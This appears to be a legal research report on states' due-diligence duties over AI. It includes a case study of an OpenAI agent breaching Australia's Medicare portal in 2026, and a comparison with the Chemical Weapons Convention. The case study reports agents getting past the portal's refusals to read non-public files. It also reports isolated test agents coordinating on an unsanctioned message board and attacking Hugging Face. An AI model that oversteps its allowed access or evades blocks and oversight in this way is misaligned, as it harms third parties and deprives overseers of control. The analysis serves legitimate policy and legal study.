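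Without the letter, B would still have a good case that D was in breach, but it would have to argue about what a reasonable inspectorate looks like, which the letter makes unnecessary. D could cite Corfu Channel, where control over territory did not prove knowledge. But even if D did not know about this particular run, it knew that companies might attempt one, since that was why it had signed the treaty. A ban that nobody monitors falls short of the vigilance that Pulp Mills requires.

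C's defence has weak points too. If the four runs used the same chips and the same data one after another, B might argue that a competent inspector would have become suspicious after the second run. If C had three inspectors for 200 data centres, its licensing system might have been largely unenforced. A reviewer would also ask what C did with the model after seizing it.

Under an obligation of conduct, C and D can be treated differently even though the models trained there are equally dangerous, which some readers will find unsatisfactory. But such an obligation gives governments a reason to build inspectorates, since an inspectorate can protect them from responsibility when a company cheats.

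### Whether a general duty exists

In the example, the duty to prevent oversized runs came from the treaty. Without a treaty, B would have to rely on a duty in general international law, and lawyers disagree about how much of a duty that law imposes.

The case for a general duty relies heavily on Corfu Channel, because the obligation the Court stated there is not limited to mines or the sea. The Trail Smelter tribunal also quoted an American scholar's statement that a state must at all times protect other states against injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction, and noted that Canada had not questioned the principle. By contrast, McDonald (2019), writing as an assistant legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, argues that due diligence may be a component of a particular rule of international law, but that only examining the rule can show whether it is. If that is right, B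 must name the obligation that required diligence of A, rather than accuse A of lacking due diligence in general.

Even the broad reading of Corfu Channel would not help B much in objecting to a training run in A. The duty covers acts "contrary to the rights of other States", and without a treaty, training a large model in one country does not obviously violate another's rights. B would have a much stronger argument that A must not knowingly allow someone on its territory to use the model to shut down B's power grid.

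Governments have had a similar argument about cyberspace for more than a decade. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means, but listed this as a voluntary norm. France, Germany and the Netherlands have since said that international law already requires it. The United Kingdom and the United States have said they do not see enough state practice to support a binding rule, and Israel and New Zealand have also expressed doubts. States still disagree about the duty to stop private hackers after decades of cross-border attacks, and they will probably not agree more quickly on AI.

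The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a topic in May 2025, according to its guide to the project, *Due diligence in international law*. It appointed Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who leads the work and drafts the reports. Her introductory first report, dated 4 March 2026, covers the history of the concept since the late nineteenth century and the Commission's earlier work, and identifies questions for later reports. The Commission discussed the report in July 2026 and has not yet adopted any rules on the topic.

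Oyarzábal's speech in that debate shows how much of the law on due diligence remains unsettled. Most of the detailed law comes from environmental cases, and Oyarzábal warned against simply treating it as a template for every other field, since some of it may not transfer without distortion. Oyarzábal also asked whether the duty depends on territory at all, which matters for harms that travel through networks. The speech included a call for closer attention to private actors, because nobody has yet drawn a clear line between a state's own duties of diligence and those of companies.

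An earlier attempt at a common theory of due diligence failed. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, set up a group to find out how far different fields share an understanding of due diligence (French and Stephens, 2014, *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*). Oyarzábal says the association discontinued the group because it lacked a workable method for comparing the fields.

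Oyarzábal suggested one way to reconcile the two sides. A general underlying rule would bar states from allowing harmful activities within their jurisdiction. Environmental law would add a more detailed duty of prevention, with its own threshold of significant harm and requirement of impact assessment. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied with that duty. This seems a fair description of the law as it stands and, if so, only the general rule applies to AI. The detailed environmental rules took decades of treaties and judgments to develop, and nobody has yet written equivalent rules for AI.

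### Applying the duty to AI

The international lawyers Antonio Coco and Talita Dias think that existing law already goes further than this. In a 2021 article on cyber operations, they argued that states do not need a special digital duty of due diligence because a patchwork of older duties already applies, including the Corfu Channel rule, the duty to prevent serious harm across borders, and protective duties under human rights law and the law of war. They have argued for applying such duties to AI as well. An advantage of this approach is that the duties depend on the harm and on the state's relation to it, so a new technology does not require a new rule. But the patchwork can leave gaps, and it would fit a cyberattack carried out with an AI model better than the training of the model.

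*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* tries to cover the earlier stage by combining the precautionary principle with the right to life. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The paper treats this as a general principle of international law that now extends beyond the environment to existential risks to humanity. The right to life requires states to take active steps to protect people from threats. Together, they would oblige states to regulate AI development even though nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is.

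Each step is open to challenge. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. In the climate opinion, the ICJ said that precaution guides states in carrying out their existing duty to prevent environmental harm, which is a more modest role than creating a duty to regulate AI. The right to life may not protect people abroad, because human rights treaties generally apply to people within a state's jurisdiction, and the Court declined to define when jurisdiction extends abroad. This would hamper a claim by B about B's own citizens. It matters less for extinction, which would also kill A's own inhabitants, to whom A would owe the duty.

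Opponents can also object that the risk is too uncertain to support a legal duty. The ICJ's reasoning only partly supports this objection. The Court agreed with the law of the sea tribunal that a state fails in its diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, which is at least a plausible indication. But the Court also said that the standard becomes more demanding as the evidence grows stronger, and the version of the precautionary principle it cited refers to cost-effective measures. Uncertainty therefore seems a poor excuse for doing nothing, but it also seems to make it hard to derive a strict cap on training from general law. Cheaper steps, such as registering large clusters,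 testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting incidents, have better support, and new evidence could justify more.

The ICJ expects more of states with developed economies and strong institutions, and it adjusts the standard to each state's circumstances instead of dividing states into developed and developing. This is fair to a poor country that hosts one foreign-owned data centre and has no officials able to audit it, but developers could move their riskiest work to the places where the law expects least. An international tribunal addressed a similar worry about seabed mining in 2011, deciding that developing countries should generally meet the same obligations as developed ones.

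The climate opinion closes part of this loophole. Limited means do not excuse undue delay or exempt a state altogether, and a state must do more as its capacity increases. Even a small government can require a data centre to identify its large customers, and can ask other states for help when it cannot verify the information. Oyarzábal stressed international cooperation for this reason. Under a treaty, a common body could send inspectors to countries that have none of their own, and host governments would then have little excuse for refusing them entry.

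The remaining objection is that due diligence is too vague for governments to know in advance what it requires. Samuel, in *The Legal Character of Due Diligence*, observes that its definition and reach are often unclear. Kulesza, by contrast, describes it as a "deliberately flexible" standard, and flexibility is useful when the technology changes every few months. A rule that listed the proper safeguards for 2023 would already be out of date. But flexibility also makes it harder for claimants to persuade a tribunal that a reasonable government would have taken a particular measure, because no text specified it.

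Technical standards can supply much of the missing detail. The ICJ accepts that binding rules, recommended technical norms and some decisions by treaty bodies can help show what diligence requires. In Pulp Mills, the judges could measure the mill against the river commission's specific limits on water quality. A body set up under an AI treaty could similarly publish thresholds for registration, a minimum frequency of audits and a deadline for responding to warnings. If the standard called for two audits a year and A had carried out none, B could prove its case without asking the judges to decide how many audits diligence requires.

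## A real incident tested against the law: OpenAI's agents and Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, a private American company, broke into an Australian government website. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking its own steps on a computer. No treaty on AI was in force, so any claim by Australia against the United States would have to rest on the general rules described so far.

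### The intrusion and the notice

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the first public account at a press conference in New York on 24 September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). On 18 June, OpenAI's researchers had set an internal model to look up public spending on medicines. The model tried the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia. The portal repeatedly refused its requests, but the model got around the blocks, read both public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. The government did not believe that the model had reached anyone's personal information.

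The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) says the research was part of an internal evaluation of the model's capabilities.

Accounts differ on what happened at three other Australian sites. Common Dreams (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's models also tried to breach the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two state bodies. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling those contacts "entirely normal" and saying they had reached only public information. But according to Information Age's later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute,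 so that contact does not seem to have been entirely normal.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion happened. It did so by emailing Services Australia's mailbox for public tip-offs, and staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the problem on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, the same day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Officials did not fully understand what the agent had done until a technical meeting with OpenAI on 22 September, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*.

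### Whom Australia held to account

Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", and complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He also set up a taskforce, referred the incident to a parliamentary committee and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. OpenAI apologised on 29 September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to the parliamentary inquiry.

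There appears to be no public record of any claim or complaint by Australia to the United States over the incident. Australia may have raised it privately, as allies often do. Australia would not lose a claim through a few months of silence. In 1992 the ICJ allowed Nauru to sue Australia over phosphate mining that had ended decades earlier, rejecting Australia's argument that Nauru had waited too long.

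The government released the taskforce's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but it has not published the findings or the report. Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Marles said the report shows that Australia's existing cyber protections are very good. His claim is hard to assess without the report, especially since Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) listed the failure to detect the breach among the matters for investigation.

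The recommendations are mostly about companies and Australia's own agencies. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes three of them. The government should consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within set times, explore legal protection for developers who report incidents and near misses, and consider a new offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. The offence would hold the company itself to something like due diligence. The government also plans an AI safety regulator, with legislation to follow in 2027. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the new standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia.

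Existing law gave Australia little to use against OpenAI. McGuirk reports that it is unclear whether the intrusion broke any Australian law. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), explained that an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot have intent, so a prosecutor would have to prove the company's intent or knowledge. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a story compiled partly with AI.

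### Attribution to the United States

State responsibility does not generally require intent, so an Australian claim would not fail merely because no human decided to break in. But on the known facts, the claim fails on attribution. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and looking up medicine spending is not an exercise of public power. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* observes that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion. The United States has not adopted the intrusion as its own since then either. Any contracts between OpenAI and the US government would matter only if one of them had commissioned this research, and even then Australia would have to argue that breaking into a foreign server was incidental to the job.

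The answer would change if a US government laboratory had been running the agent. A state is responsible for its officials even when they disobey instructions, so it would be strange if it could escape responsibility because those officials had given the task to software that went beyond what they asked.

### A duty to prevent, and what Washington knew in June

Australia's other argument would be that the United States failed to prevent the intrusion. Australia would first need to show that international law required the United States to try. The closest rule comes from the Corfu Channel case, and the United States is among the governments that doubt that rule is binding in cyberspace.

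Australia would then have to identify the right that the intrusion violated, and governments disagree about that too. France regards another state's penetration of its government systems as a breach of its sovereignty, whereas the United Kingdom has doubted that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. Even lawyers who accept a duty of due diligence often confine it to serious cases. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a study by experts convened at NATO's cyber defence centre, applies the duty to operations with "serious adverse consequences" for another state. Albanese called the direct implications of this incident minor, and Australia has since published the information that the agent took.

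Even if Australia won all of those arguments, it would still have to show what the US authorities knew, or should have known, by 18 June. No public evidence shows that they knew about this agent, and OpenAI did not discover the intrusion until August. Earlier signs of trouble were not yet public. The research lab Transluce later found that OpenAI's models had tried in May to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and a public data site called Data USA. OpenAI's models had also broken into RubyGems, an online coding service, earlier in the year, and Common Dreams reports that this came out only in September.

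The argument that the United States should have known is better, though still weak. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic came six days before the intrusion, and the request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 came the same month. So officials knew that the newest models could be dangerously good at hacking, and they could influence the companies. But their measures concerned who could use a model. The Medicare agent was an internal model used by its own developer, and nobody had told it to hack anything, so limiting customers' access would not have stopped it.

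Australia might reply that the United States was unaware because it had never required companies to report such incidents. This would be Australia's strongest argument, but it depends on a duty to set up a reporting system, and general international law probably does not yet impose one for AI.

Some facts that could change this assessment are not public. Nobody has disclosed whether or when OpenAI first told any US agency about the Medicare intrusion, or when its own staff learned of the attempts in May. It is also unclear whether any government body took part in the evaluation and which country the agent's computers were in. If an official had received a report about the May attempts before 18 June, the United States would be in a much more awkward position.

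Even a successful claim would probably bring Australia only a declaration or an apology. The intrusion seems to have caused little financial loss beyond the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, and a tribunal can take a claimant's own negligence into account when it sets reparation. OpenAI's apology would not count as an apology from the United States. Australia would also need to find a tribunal that could hear the claim, since the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

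### The Hugging Face intrusion in July

In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Because the Hugging Face intrusion happened after the Medicare intrusion, it cannot show what the United States should have foreseen in June, but it matters for later incidents. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the ICJ held that the duty to prevent genocide under the Genocide Convention arises once a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The same approach would make sense here. Once the Hugging Face intrusion was public, the US authorities could no longer plausibly say that an agent attacking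 outside systems during a test was unforeseeable. They did not need to know which system would be next. In August, according to the Lowy Institute, Anthropic also caught its own agents attacking other people's infrastructure, so by then the problem was not confined to one company.

The intrusion also points to a precaution that seems easy to take. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by reviewing its agents' past activity after the July attacks. The US government could have asked every large developer to do the same and hand over the results. Had it done so in July, it might have learned of the Medicare intrusion about a month before Australia did. It would then have been in Albania's position in Corfu Channel, with time to give a warning.

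American politicians have not agreed that the state should supervise this work. Common Dreams reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson was among lawmakers insisting that the industry should regulate itself. His opinion does not itself breach any legal obligation. But if another agent broke into a foreign government's systems in 2027 and the United States still had no rules on testing, the victim would have a much stronger case on foreseeability than Australia had in June, though it would still have to prove the underlying duty.

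### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Could the United States point to this suit if another state accused it of doing nothing about OpenAI?

It could, because the acts of California's authorities count as acts of the United States. This rule usually works against federal governments. In the LaGrand case of 1999, the ICJ told the United States to try to stop Arizona from executing a German national, and noted that Arizona's governor had to act in line with the country's international undertakings. But a federal state can also rely on the efforts of its constituent units, so the United States would not have to show that a federal agency had brought the case.

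California's suit, however, would be a weak defence to a claim about the Medicare portal. California filed it five months after the intrusion, so it is not evidence of any effort to prevent the intrusion in June. The suit concerns the attack on Hugging Face, and a judgment for California would give Australia no remedy. A tribunal would also look at the whole national system, and one state's lawsuit may be a sign of active enforcement or of a gap left by the federal government. Texas has also sued OpenAI, but Bot Mutiny describes that case as concerning the safety of ChatGPT and access by minors.

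The suit would help the United States more in a dispute about later incidents, particularly if it led to a court order on how OpenAI tests its agents. But a future claimant could cite California's allegation of foreseeability against the United States. An allegation about what a company should have foreseen is not an admission about what the government should have foreseen, though the distinction would be hard to maintain if the company's earlier incidents were already public.

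### What a treaty duty would have changed

Nothing in the public record suggests that the US government notified Australia of the intrusion. OpenAI did, though it was under no clear obligation to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Washington has announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The US already shares intelligence closely with Australia, so this case mainly lacked a duty to notify rather than a means of communication.

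The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, is a good model. When an accident may send significant radiation across a border, the state where it happened must notify the affected states "forthwith", even if a private company runs the facility. An affected state only has to show that the other state failed to give notice, not that the company acted for that state or that the state was careless about safety.

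Suppose an AI treaty had required developers to report an intrusion to their own government within 72 hours of discovering it, and the government to tell the affected state within another 48. The dates would have looked like this:

| Event | What happened | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 18 June | 18 June |
| OpenAI discovers it | 11 August | 11 August |
| US government learns of it | Not publicly known | By 14 August |
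| Australia learns of it | 10 September, by email to a public mailbox | By 16 August, through a named contact |

Australia would have heard at least 25 days earlier. If OpenAI had told the US government on time and the government had not passed the report on, the United States would have been in breach, and the dates alone would have been enough to prove it. If OpenAI had not reported the incident, whether the United States was in breach would have depended on whether it had made reporting compulsory and enforced the rule. Careful drafters would also require each government to name an office that monitors messages around the clock, since part of the delay was on Australia's side.

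A duty to notify would not have shortened the 54 days between the intrusion and its discovery. To address that delay, the treaty would need a duty to supervise that covered internal testing as well as released models. The United States might then have had to require developers to monitor what their agents did online, and to stop a test when an agent tried to get past a refusal. In Information Age, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, proposed the simpler measure of disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would not suit a test of online research, but an inspector could fairly ask why this agent needed unrestricted access.

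The drafters' hardest choice would be which incidents to include. A threshold of serious harm, like the one in the nuclear convention, would probably have excluded the Medicare intrusion, although Australia plainly wanted to know about it. Without a threshold, governments could receive more reports than they can read. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs and led it to notify dozens of third parties. One workable rule would require prompt notice whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to a government system, however little data it takes, and a periodic report on lesser incidents and near misses.

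## National laws that carry a treaty's bans to companies: the Chemical Weapons Convention

After the Medicare intrusion, Australia found that it had little criminal law to use against OpenAI. A treaty can require every party to have such laws before anything goes wrong. The most developed example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and its Article VII requires each of the 193 parties to impose the same bans on people and companies. The treaty also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which keeps track of these national laws and inspects chemical plants.

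### The Aum Shinrikyo attack

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released the nerve agent sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. They killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. The group had made the sarin itself, in a building near Mount Fuji, with chemicals bought through companies it controlled.

Japan had signed the convention but not yet ratified it. Even if Japan had already been bound by a treaty whose only rule was that no state may make or use chemical weapons, the attack would not have put it in breach. No official had ordered the attack or helped with it, and the group's acts were not attributable to Japan under any of the rules of attribution.

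Japanese law had a similar gap. Late in 1994 police found chemical traces of sarin in soil near the group's compound, but making sarin was not in itself a crime. The police had other reasons to hesitate, including the group's legal status as a religious organisation, but a ban on production would have let them investigate the plant without first connecting the group to a killing. Parliament passed such a ban in April 1995, a month after the attack.

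The attack gave governments a vivid reason to take Article VII seriously, though negotiators had finished the article two years earlier. The OPCW still cites terrorism when it explains why national laws matter.

### What Article VII requires

The first paragraph of Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each party to adopt "the necessary measures" to implement the treaty, in accordance with its constitutional processes. A government can therefore use one statute or several, and federal or provincial law. The paragraph then sets out three duties that leave less choice.

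Clause (a) requires the state to prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning people and companies, from doing anything the treaty forbids a state to do. The ban must cover the state's whole territory and any other place under its jurisdiction. It must also include penal legislation, so permits and administrative fines alone would not be enough. This is close to an obligation of result, so a party without such a law is in breach.

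Clause (b) bars the state from permitting forbidden activities in any place under its control. This matters most when a state controls land outside its own territory, such as land its army occupies, where its ordinary criminal law may not apply.

Clause (c) extends the penal law to the state's nationals wherever they are. In 1993, for example, Aum Shinrikyo bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia, where Australian police later found evidence that its members had tested sarin on sheep. A Japanese law that applied only within Japan would not have covered those tests. But clause (c) mentions only natural persons, so the treaty requires a state's law to cover a national who makes nerve agent abroad but not the company that sent the chemist there.

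The other paragraphs deal mainly with administration. Parties must give each other legal assistance and put the safety of people and the environment first. Each must set up a national authority as its point of contact with the OPCW and other parties, and must tell the OPCW what laws and administrative measures it has adopted. They must also protect confidential information and cooperate with the OPCW's staff.

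Dorn and Scott (1995), in *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, identified this as the first disarmament treaty to require penal legislation specifically. They also found Article VII weak because it does not make clear that the legislation must bind government officials and soldiers. In common law countries such as Canada, a statute generally binds the government only if it is worded to do so. A state could therefore satisfy the wording of clause (a) with a law that does not bind its own weapons laboratory, though the laboratory's work would still be the state's act and a direct breach of the treaty.

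### A private plant under inspection

Suppose a private company in state A makes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that ink and textile manufacturers also use. The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains riskier industrial chemicals, including thiodiglycol, that companies usually make in modest amounts. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals are also open to inspection, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

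The company deals first with A's national authority, not the OPCW. According to an OPCW checklist for legislators, national law must require people and companies to report what the authority needs for its declarations. The authority combines the company's figures with those of other plants and sends the OPCW a declaration every year. This takes a lot of work. Officials in India were expected to have to collect data continuously from factories across the country, according to the background to India's implementing act on the legal database Indian Kanoon.

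If the plant makes more than ten tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, the OPCW may inspect it. The OPCW notifies A at least 48 hours before the inspectors arrive. A's officials accompany the inspectors, who look over the buildings and equipment, interview staff, read production records and may take samples. The inspectors check whether the declaration was accurate and whether anyone has diverted the chemical to a weapon.

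The inspectors write a factual report, and A may attach comments before the report goes to the OPCW's Director-General. According to Dorn and Scott, if the report leaves uncertainties, the Director-General must ask A to clear them up. If A does so, the report stays confidential, and other governments may never learn of the problem. The Director-General must inform the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member governing board, only if the uncertainties remain or the facts suggest that A has not met its obligations.

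| Stage | Who learns of it |
|---|---|
| The company reports its production | A's national authority |
| A submits its annual declaration | The OPCW's staff, and other parties on request |
| Inspectors report on a routine visit | A and the OPCW's Director-General |
| A problem remains unresolved | The Executive Council |
| The Council refers a breach upwards | All parties, and in grave cases the United Nations |

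Dorn and Scott saw an advantage in this secrecy. The Director-General can offer to keep a problem quiet if A fixes it, which gives A a good reason to act quickly. Companies will also show inspectors more if they trust the inspectors not to pass trade secrets to rivals. But other states have to trust the Director-General's judgement about which problems deserve their attention.

### When the plant's failure becomes the state's failure

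Suppose the inspectors find that the plant made 60 tonnes last year, not the 40 that A declared. Perhaps someone at the company typed the wrong figure. A made the declaration, so strictly speaking A has given the OPCW false information, but it can correct the figure and the matter will probably end there.

The company may instead have hidden 20 tonnes and sold them to a group that wanted to make mustard gas. In that case, the company has committed a crime under A's law, and the sale is not A's act. A has probably met its obligations if its law covered the offence, its authority had checked the company's reports with reasonable care, and its police are now investigating. A has failed to meet them if its law contained no such offence, if the authority saw the discrepancy and ignored it, or if A refuses to let the inspectors return.

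Article VI of the treaty requires each party to adopt the measures necessary "to ensure" that toxic chemicals on its territory serve only permitted purposes. The better reading is that A must have a system capable of preventing diversion and must run it properly, because A promised only to adopt measures. B could argue for a stricter reading of "to ensure", under which A breached the article because 20 tonnes went to a weapons maker.

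The treaty does not settle which obligation, if any, a state has breached when one of its citizens uses a chemical weapon. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, gives the example of a citizen who does so while fighting in an insurgency abroad. The state might have broken the ban on use, failed to enact or extend its law, or simply had no means of enforcing that law abroad. Trapp, who spent 13 years on the OPCW's staff, notes that the treaty neither ranks breaches by gravity nor separates technical failures from material ones. He thinks the state's responsibility would obviously differ from that of a state that used the weapon itself.

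### Articles IX and XII

If B suspects that A is covering for the company, it can ask A for an explanation under Article IX without waiting for a routine inspection, and A must reply within ten days. (If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of a draft AI treaty, shortens this to five days because digital developments spread so quickly.) If the answer does not satisfy B, it can ask again through the Executive Council, which must forward the request within 24 hours, and A has another ten days to reply. The Council can then appoint experts to examine the evidence. B can also ask for a special session of the Council and, if its doubts persist after 60 days, of the Conference, in which every party has a seat.

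B can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in A at any time, including sites that A never declared. A has no right to refuse, but it can negotiate over which areas the inspectors see. The Council can block a frivolous request only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The final report goes to all parties, unlike the report of a routine inspection.

Governments have been reluctant to use this power. When reports of new chemical attacks in Syria emerged in 2014, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. Trapp explains that governments feared the political risks, and the OPCW instead set up fact-finding missions that depended on Syria's consent.

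Article XII, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, provides for escalating responses if A is in breach and does not put things right. The Council first asks A to remedy the problem by a certain date. If A fails, the Conference may restrict or suspend A's rights under the treaty until it complies. If forbidden activities could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures, which can include economic sanctions. It must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The Conference can't expel A, and its measures are directed only at the state, so punishing the company is left to A's courts.

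The OPCW has suspended one state's rights under this article. Its investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote and hold office. The government responsible fell in December 2024, but the suspension remained in place. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, as Abdulghany recounts in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Sixty-six other parties had co-sponsored Qatar's draft decision, according to the Qatari Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

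Syria had also failed to report any implementing law, but that was not why it lost its vote. The OPCW has never used Article XII against a state merely for lacking such a law.

### The record since 2003

Many parties joined the convention and then did little to implement it. Trapp writes that some saw no need to do anything after ratifying. Even the United States, which had helped negotiate the treaty, was late to pass its own law and declare its chemical industry.

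The Conference responded in October 2003 with the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003). It gave every party until November 2005 to appoint a national authority, pass the necessary laws and send the OPCW the text of those laws. OPCW staff were to find out what was holding each state back and offer technical help, and the plan encouraged governments with working laws to advise those without.

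Two years turned out to be too short. In the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005), the Conference called the plan a success but acknowledged that a "sizeable number" of parties still had work to do. It told the Council to consult any state that still sent no information and ask that state to redress the situation. Under Article XII, ignoring such a request can lead to suspension. The OPCW did not go that far, and it spoke of implementation deficiencies rather than non-compliance to avoid political animosity. It later added internships for the officials who draft legislation.

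The annual count now distinguishes laws that cover all of the basic measures from laws that cover only some. The basic measures include definitions, bans, penalties, controls on transfers and the extension to nationals abroad. These are the results in the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), which gives the position on 31 July 2025:

| Parties with | 2013 | 2024 | 2025 |
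|---|---|---|---|
| A law covering all the basic measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
| A law covering some of them | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| No reported law | 47 | 29 | 27 |

Twenty-eight years after the treaty took effect, about two-thirds of the parties had a complete law implementing it. The number rose by 23 in 12 years, and at that pace the remaining 63 would need more than three decades to pass one. Criminal provisions are more widespread than the other parts of the law, with 153 states reporting a full ban on chemical weapons and 150 reporting full penalties for breaking it. Every party except Somalia has a national authority. The OPCW attributes the delays in passing laws to elections, staff turnover, a shortage of expertise and governments' more pressing concerns.

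A slow but cooperative approach may be tolerable for chemical weapons, since many of the states without complete laws have little chemical industry. But if the parties to an AI treaty took as long to outlaw oversized training runs, developers would release several generations of models before the laws were in place, and a developer could look for a country that had not yet passed one.

### Prosecutions and Bond v. United States

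There are few known prosecutions, and most defendants have been individuals. In 2010 an English court sentenced Ian Davison to ten years for offences that included making ricin, a poison listed in Schedule 1. In the United States, Demetrius Crocker received 30 years for trying to obtain a nerve agent from an undercover investigator.

Prosecutors have used other laws against traders and companies. A Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat in 2005 of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq thiodiglycol in the 1980s, which Iraq used to make mustard gas. In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies that had shipped chemicals to Syria without the required licences. The Belgian case is probably the more useful precedent for AI, because a prosecutor who charges a company with lacking a licence doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to help make a weapon.

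A broad criminal ban can also cause problems in court. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that a friend was pregnant and that Bond's husband was the father. In 2006 and 2007 she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread irritant chemicals on the mailbox, the car and the front door. The chemicals slightly burned the friend's thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the U.S. statute that implements the convention, and she received six years in prison.

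The statute's wording seemed to cover Bond. It follows the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical (reproduced by the University of Oslo), which includes any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. But in *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously set aside her conviction. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to reach purely local crimes, which US states normally prosecute. The other three thought that the statute did cover Bond, but that Congress had no constitutional power to reach her conduct.

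The United States' obligations stayed the same after the decision, because a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. The decision also did not necessarily put the country in breach, since Pennsylvania could still prosecute an assault like Bond's and Article VII does not require the law to be federal. But the case shows that a court can read a statute more narrowly than the treaty even when the statute copies the treaty's words faithfully, and this risk is greatest where the words are broad and the conduct looks trivial.

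### Similar duties with weaker review

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had already required each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons within its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control (text from the University of Oregon). "Prevent" sounds more demanding than anything in Article VII of the chemical treaty. But Article IV does not expressly require criminal penalties or laws that apply to nationals abroad, and the biological treaty has no routine inspections and no counterpart to the OPCW.

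If B believed a laboratory in A was growing a forbidden agent, B could consult A or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto a decision. Governments have been trying to strengthen the treaty. According to CBW Events, the agenda of a working group due to meet in Geneva in August 2026 included verification and national implementation.

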